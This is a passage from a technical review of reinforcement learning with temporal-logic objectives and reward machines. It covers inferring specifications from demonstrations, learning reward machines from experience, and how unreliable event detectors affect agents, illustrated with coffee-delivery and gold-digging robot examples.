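Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method, GenZ-LTL, can miss a solution for this reason. As a safeguard against impossible subgoals, the robot switches to another subgoal if it takes much longer over one than it ever did in training. In one test, the robot had to reach either a place where the blue and green zones overlapped or the magenta zone, but blue and green didn't overlap. With the earlier methods the robot got stuck, while with GenZ-LTL it switched to magenta. But the robot in the locked room has no other subgoal to switch to.

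Guo and colleagues add that an agent that can restart in the same environment could try every possible sequence of subgoals. This helps if the mistake was to visit places in the wrong order, but not with the two coffee machines, because both routes follow the same sequence, "coffee, then office". The agent would have to learn that its choice of machine affects what it can do afterwards.

*Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) addresses this by making each skill depend on the subgoals still to come. The agent can then go to a different coffee machine when "get coffee" is followed by "office" than when "get coffee" is the only subgoal. Training starts with single subgoals and moves to longer sequences once the success rate passes a threshold. In each episode, the algorithm generates several random sequences and trains on the one with the lowest estimated value.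 According to Jackermeier and Abate, the method covers only part of LTL, excluding "and" and tasks that never end, and ignores safety when choosing a plan.

GenZ-LTL achieved its strong results in environments where considering only the next subgoal does little harm. ZoneEnv is an open area and LetterWorld's edges wrap around, so an agent that has reached one region can nearly always get to the others. Neither environment has doors that lock, supplies that run out or objects that break. A household robot faces all of these, and they are the situations in which a policy given only the next subgoal is most likely to fail.

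## Experiments on learned objectives and unreliable event detectors

In most of the experiments so far, the agent started with the right formula and a detector that never made mistakes. A real robot may have neither, because its designer may only be able to demonstrate the task and its camera may mistake a printer for a coffee machine. Whether an objective carries over to a new environment then also depends on how the agent learned it and how reliably the agent detects the events that the objective refers to.

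### Inferring a formula from demonstrations

Suppose five people each steer a robot to a charger without letting it touch lava. All five demonstrations fit "reach the charger", "reach the charger and never touch lava" and "do anything at all". To choose between such specifications, the 2018 NIPS paper with the recharge-and-lava example treats one as likely if the demonstrators satisfy it far more often than a robot that picks its actions at random.

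Let d be the share of demonstrations that satisfy the specification, and c the probability that random actions satisfy it. The score is the information gain

d ln(d/c) + (1 − d) ln((1 − d)/(1 − c)).

With n demonstrations and no prior preference among the candidates, the probability of a specification is roughly proportional to e to the power of n times this gain. The method assumes that a demonstrator does at least as well as chance, so it rules out any specification with d below c. Without that rule, "reach the charger" and "never reach the charger" would score the same.

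Here are some invented values of c for the five demonstrations:

| Specification | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Chance c | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do anything at all | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reach the charger | 5 of 5 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Reach the charger, never touch lava | 5 of 5 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The same, if one person had strayed into lava | 4 of 5 | 0.05 | 1.91 |

Adding the rule about lava makes the specification 6⁵ = 7,776 times as likely as "reach the charger" alone. If one of the five people had strayed into lava on the way to the charger, the specification with the rule would still be about 34 times as likely, so the method tolerates some bad demonstrations.

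The score favours strict specifications. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if one specification implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter one never scores lower. "Follow exactly one of these five paths" might have c = 0.0001 and a gain of 9.2, higher than any in the table, but it would be useless in any other building. Only the choice of candidates keeps such a specification from winning, so the designer has to list specifications that could plausibly apply elsewhere.

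The chance c also depends on the environment. In a building without lava, random actions satisfy "reach the charger" and "reach the charger, never touch lava" equally often, so the two specifications tie. Logical specifications therefore have the same limit as the reward weights that Larian and colleagues studied.

In the paper's one experiment, the robot already knew that it had to recharge and avoid lava. Five demonstrations in a grid showed it a further rule, which was to dry off after stepping in water before recharging. A small grammar generated 930 candidates, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". The method recovered exactly the right rule:

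H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown))

Here H means "at every step so far", P means "at some step so far" and S means "since". Yellow tiles are chargers, blue tiles are water and brown tiles are for drying. The formula requires that whenever the robot recharges after being in water, it has stayed out of water since it last dried off.

Checking a demonstration against a formula is quick, but computing c is hard in general. The algorithm therefore skips any formula that fits no more demonstrations than a stricter one. It computed c for only 172 of the 930 candidates, and the search took about 95 seconds.

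The robot could then join the new rule to its old task with "and", so that any trajectory satisfying the combined formula satisfies both parts. If it instead added two learned rewards, its behaviour would depend on their relative scales and on the discount factor. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues say that the combined formula would still require both parts if a charger disappeared, but they did not test an agent in the altered grid.

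### When the demonstrator can slip

A failed demonstration can also be informative. If someone steers towards a charger and keeps correcting for the wind but is finally blown into lava, an observer can still tell what they were trying to do. The 2018 score does not capture this information because it depends only on how many demonstrations succeed.

Its underlying model also treats chance events as if demonstrators could control them. Suppose a long route always reaches the charger, while on a short route the wind blows the robot into lava half the time. A robot that picks a route at random takes the long one with probability 0.5, the short one successfully with probability 0.25, and the short one unsuccessfully with probability 0.25. For a demonstrator who always succeeds, the model removes the failures and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. It therefore predicts that the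 demonstrator takes the short route a third of the time and is never blown into the lava.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) corrects this by requiring each predicted action to depend only on what has already happened. If θ is the value the demonstrator places on success, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its expected value, which is θ for the long route and θ/2 for the short one. The model predicts the long route 88% of the time with θ = 4, and more than 99% with θ = 10. The demonstrator's actions now count as evidence even if the wind spoils the result.

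This requires reasoning about every point where the demonstrator could have acted differently. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia store the tree of possible histories in a binary decision diagram, a data structure that merges identical branches, and prove that the diagram's size grows at most linearly with episode length.

Both methods choose from a fixed list of candidates. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) removes that restriction. It provisionally labels trajectories as successes or failures, choosing labels that would make the demonstrations less surprising, and then searches for an automaton that fits them. It repeats these two steps. If the designer already knows part of the task, a single demonstration can be enough to identify the rest.

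### Inferring a reward machine from experience

An agent that sees rewards during training can look for a reward machine that explains them. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) builds on JIRP, an earlier method that learns the machine and the policy together. The agent learns a policy using its current guess at the machine. Whenever a trajectory earns rewards that the machine doesn't predict, the agent stores it as a counterexample. A logic solver then finds the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples, trying machines with one state, then two, and so on.

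In the coffee task, the agent might start with a one-state machine that never gives a reward. The agent's first successful delivery contradicts that machine, and the smallest one that fits has a single state and gives a reward of 1 for entering the office. When the agent next enters the office without coffee, it earns nothing. No one-state machine fits both trajectories, so the solver adds a second state to record that the agent has picked up coffee.

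But that last counterexample may never occur. If the entrance, the coffee room and the office lie in a line, nobody can reach the office without going through the coffee room, so the one-state machine that gives 1 for entering the office predicts every reward correctly. In a new building with the office next to the entrance, a robot following the same machine's rewards would go straight to the office without coffee.

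A person or a language model translating instructions into logic can have the same problem. "Get coffee and go to the office" might become F coffee ∧ F office, which also allows the office to come first, and no trajectory in the first building can reveal the mistake.

How far a learned reward machine can be trusted depends on which trajectories are possible. Corazza and colleagues explain that if two reward machines disagree on any label sequence the agent could produce, they disagree on one no longer than the product of three numbers: the environment's state count and the state counts of the two machines. For a grid of 100 cells, a true machine with four states and a learned machine with two, that is 800 steps. An agent that keeps exploring in episodes of at least that length will eventually find the disagreement.

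This makes a learned machine portable to a limited extent. The label sequences the agent can produce depend on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. If a machine is correct on every possible sequence when the robot slips with probability 0.1, it's still correct at 0.3 with the same floor plan and labels. Opening a new door makes new sequences possible, and the machine may be wrong about them.

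### Equally good automata that differ

Corazza and colleagues tested this kind of inference on a related problem, where the automaton tracks a hidden change in the environment's dynamics instead of a reward. In one of their two environments, the agent treats a patient on a 5 × 5 grid. At first, the patient's symptoms worsen with probability 0.75 per step. If the agent visits four gene sites in the order G₁, G₂, G₁, G₄, the symptoms improve with probability 0.75 per step from then on. The agent never observes this change directly. The agent can also give medicine, which relieves symptoms but has harmful side effects.

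In the other environment, the agent controls three traffic lights, exactly one of which is red. At each step it holds the red light in place or advances it to the next junction. Three hold-advance pairs in a row cause permanent congestion, so here the agent has to avoid triggering the change. Two advances in a row end the episode.

The learner needs "markers", events that can occur only before the change or only after it. Symptoms that worsen show that the change hasn't happened yet, for example, and symptoms that improve without medicine show that it has. Corazza and colleagues trained each agent 50 times for 500,000 steps, with these average returns at the end:

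| Agent | Gene therapy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with the inferred automaton | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Deep Q-network that sees the last four steps | 38.1 | 46.1 |
| Q-learning without memory | 32.0 | 21.2 |

The agent with the inferred automaton came within about 0.1 points of one given the true automaton from the start. The first agent revised its automaton only 2.2 times on average in the gene-therapy environment and 4.6 times in traffic.

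For gene therapy, all 50 runs recovered the true five-state automaton. For traffic, all 50 found a seven-state automaton that was correct on every history an agent could continue from, but some of these automata differed from the true one and from each other. They differed only on sequences with two advances in a row, after which the episode is over and no marker can appear. These differences don't matter under the original rules, but if a new controller allowed two advances in a row, the automata could differ on whether the congestion had started.

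The markers are also sensitive to changes in P, and the solver treats each marker as certain. If some patients' symptoms occasionally worsened even after successful treatment, false information from a single such step could make the solver rule out the correct automaton. An older method by Eden Abadi and Ronen Brafman needs no markers because it compares estimated probabilities of the next state. However, it needs repeated samples of similar histories and can distinguish them only approximately.

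### Scoring whole trajectories with a neural network

Some objectives are hard to state in terms of named events at all. An alternative is to show people pairs of trajectories, ask which they prefer, and train a neural network to predict their choices. In the usual model, the probability that someone prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

where R is the score that the network gives to a trajectory.

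If R is an undiscounted sum of Markov rewards, it can't represent some preferences about order. Suppose one trajectory takes the robot from a corridor to the coffee machine, back to the corridor, to the office and back to the corridor, while another visits the office first. Both consist of the same four transitions, so any Markov reward gives them the same sum, and the model predicts that people choose each half the time. A network that processes the trajectory in order can give them different scores.

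*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early et al., 2022) trains recurrent networks on scores for whole trajectories and infers how much each step contributed. *Preference Transformer* (Kim et al., 2023) learns from human choices between trajectories and gives more weight to the steps that seem to have influenced the choice. Neither method needs a labelling function, which is an advantage when nobody can list the relevant events in advance.

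But without a labelling function, we can't separately tell the robot what "coffee machine" means in a new building, so the network has to recognise the new machine by itself. Like the solver, the network can also learn the wrong rule from a building whose rooms lie in a line. In both papers, the agents train in the environments that the labelled trajectories come from, so good performance there doesn't show that the learned rewards transfer.

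### What one false detection does

Methods that do use propositions need a detector for each proposition. Suppose the coffee detector reports coffee on 0.5% of the steps where there is none. A single false report moves the reward machine from u₀ to u₁, and no transition leads back. For the rest of the episode, the robot heads for the office without coffee. If the reward machine also computes the training reward, the robot gets a reward when it arrives. A missed detection usually does less damage here, because the robot can try the coffee machine again.

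Errors accumulate over a trip. In 20 steps without coffee, the chance of at least one false report is about 10%. On a slippery floor where the same trip takes 100 steps, the chance is about 39%. A change in P can therefore make the machine's state less reliable even if the detector and the formula stay the same.

Rare events make this worse. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, consider an office map with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. Their example sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. When it reports coffee, the probability that there really is a coffee machine is

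(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

The map has only one office, so a report from an equally accurate office sensor would be right just 48% of the time.

These probabilities don't carry over to other buildings. With ten coffee machines in 108 cells, a report from the same coffee sensor would be right about 91% of the time. The agent would have to adjust its confidence in its labels for the new building, though it could keep the formula "coffee, then office" unchanged.

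### Keeping a belief about the machine's state

An agent with unreliable detectors can track how likely each machine state is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compare three ways to do this. Their running example is a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite.

The simplest method treats the detector's best guess as the truth. For example, one cell contains pyrite, but the detector assigns a probability of 0.6 to gold. The robot digs there and goes to the depot as if it had gold. Li and colleagues point out that this error carries over into every later estimate of the machine's state.

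Another method keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it after every step, as if detections were independent. This can make the probabilities badly wrong. Suppose the robot digs in a cell that it believes contains gold with probability 0.3. Its belief that it has gold rises to 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two and 0.97 after ten. But the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so digging there again provides no new evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.3. In the experiments, agents using this method dug in the same cell repeatedly.

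Li and colleagues recommend training a model to predict the machine's state directly from the entire history. Such a model can learn that repeated digs in one cell are not separate pieces of evidence. For the gold problem, it is enough to update the belief only the first time the robot digs in a cell.

They also tested the methods in three larger environments. They trained the detectors and the models of the machine's state on 2,000 correctly labelled episodes from each environment, collected with a random policy. The agents received true rewards during training but had to act without them afterwards.

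In one environment, a car must collect a package and return home without running a red light, but its camera only faces forwards. With the best-guess method, the car often reversed through the red light, where the camera couldn't see it. In another, a cleaning robot must make sure a kitchen is clean before leaving the house. With independent updates, the robot often stayed in the foyer, where each moment slightly raised its belief that the chores were already done, although nothing in the kitchen had changed. The third environment involved matching colour names to coloured pillars.

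Agents that directly predicted the reward machine's state learned about as fast as agents with perfect labels and performed similarly in the end. A recurrent network that received the observations but did not use the reward machine learned little in any of the environments. The task's structure was therefore useful even with unreliable labels, provided the agent handled its uncertainty properly.

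Direct prediction is the most accurate method, but it gives up some of the reuse across tasks that makes logical tasks attractive. The model predicts the states of one particular reward machine, so a new task generally needs a new model and new training data, whereas a detector for "gold" or "red light" works with any formula that uses those words.

Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, as a detector for the traffic-light task. They gave it images and written descriptions of the propositions, with no task-specific training. On 100 recorded trajectories, it was nearly as useful for estimating the machine's state as a detector trained on correct labels. This suggests that a designer could move some tasks to a new environment without training new detectors. Because the test used only recorded trips, it did not show whether a car guided by GPT-4o would stop at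 the light.

Li and colleagues prove that access to the true labels doesn't change the optimal behaviour if the agent observes the full state of the environment, because the agent could in principle learn which states produce which labels. If part of the state is hidden, as with the kitchen, the labels may contain information that the agent can't get any other way.

### Learning the machine from unreliable labels

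Parac and colleagues combine both problems. Their agent has to infer the reward machine, and the labels it learns from are noisy. The method, Prob-IRM, works roughly as follows:

1. The agent records how likely each event was at each step of an episode.
2. It samples ten possible versions of the episode from these probabilities. If coffee has a probability of 0.65 at some step, about six or seven of the ten versions include coffee there.
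3. A logic-based learning program looks for a machine that is simple and explains most of the samples. It may leave unlikely ones unexplained.
4. The agent trains with the new machine and a belief about the machine's current state. It infers a new machine if its beliefs at the end of episodes disagree too much with the actual outcomes.

Step 4 relies on the assumption that the agent always knows whether an episode ended in success, in failure or without a result, even if the events are uncertain.

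As the policy improves, the agent follows nearly the same successful route every time, so new episodes provide little information about other routes or about failures. Parac and colleagues therefore also generate examples from the current machine, so that the learner doesn't forget valid alternatives. These examples can only preserve what that machine got right or wrong, and can't show what would happen in a different building.

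In the main tests, only the detector for the first event in each task was noisy, except in the task where the robot may collect coffee and mail in either order, where both of those detectors were noisy. Parac and colleagues set the noise so that a positive report was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. These tests are milder than they may seem, because on the map with two coffee machines, a sensor would have to be right about 99.5% of the time to reach even the 80% level. The 99% sensor in their own example is therefore worse than any in the main tests.

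At these levels, Prob-IRM solved nearly all the tasks and mostly matched an agent with a correct hand-written machine, though it usually took longer to learn. It fell short on one set of maps in the task of visiting four places in order with 80% reliable reports. An earlier method for learning machines, which treats every label as correct, did well in the office without noise but much worse with it, and failed to converge on the four-place task with noise. A recurrent network without a machine failed all three office tasks, even with perfect labels.

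The recurrent network did better in a continuous environment where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls. It eventually solved one task with three colours, learned another much more slowly than Prob-IRM, and made no progress on a task with four colours. The method that trusts every label also failed the four-colour task, even without noise, so its failure there isn't evidence about noisy labels. Parac and colleagues attribute it to their set-up, which gave the method so many counterexamples at once that it ran out of time.

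When reports for every place were 80% reliable, agents learned to visit up to three places in order. Performance began to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five. If each required detection is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all of them are correct 51% of the time for three places and 33% for five. Longer tasks therefore give the learner fewer clean examples from which to infer the machine.

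When all the relevant detectors in the coffee task were noisy, the inferred machine worked better than the correct one. With the correct machine, small chances of false coffee and office reports added up until the agent believed it had finished, which could end the episode early. This belief grew more slowly with the inferred machine, which suited those sensors better, but there's no reason to expect the same advantage with more accurate sensors or in a building where coffee machines are more common.

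Prob-IRM updates its beliefs as if each detection were independent, the approach that caused the repeated digging in the gold example. This approach suits the simulated sensors in the main tests, which have fixed error rates. Parac and colleagues also tried classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 scores, which combine false and missed detections and equal 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. With these classifiers, neither the inferred machine nor the hand-written one led to an optimal policy. The test doesn't isolate the cause, because the classifiers differed from the simulated sensors in several ways. One possible cause is that a classifier may make the same mistake every time the robot passes a certain cell, and independent updates handle such repeated errors badly.
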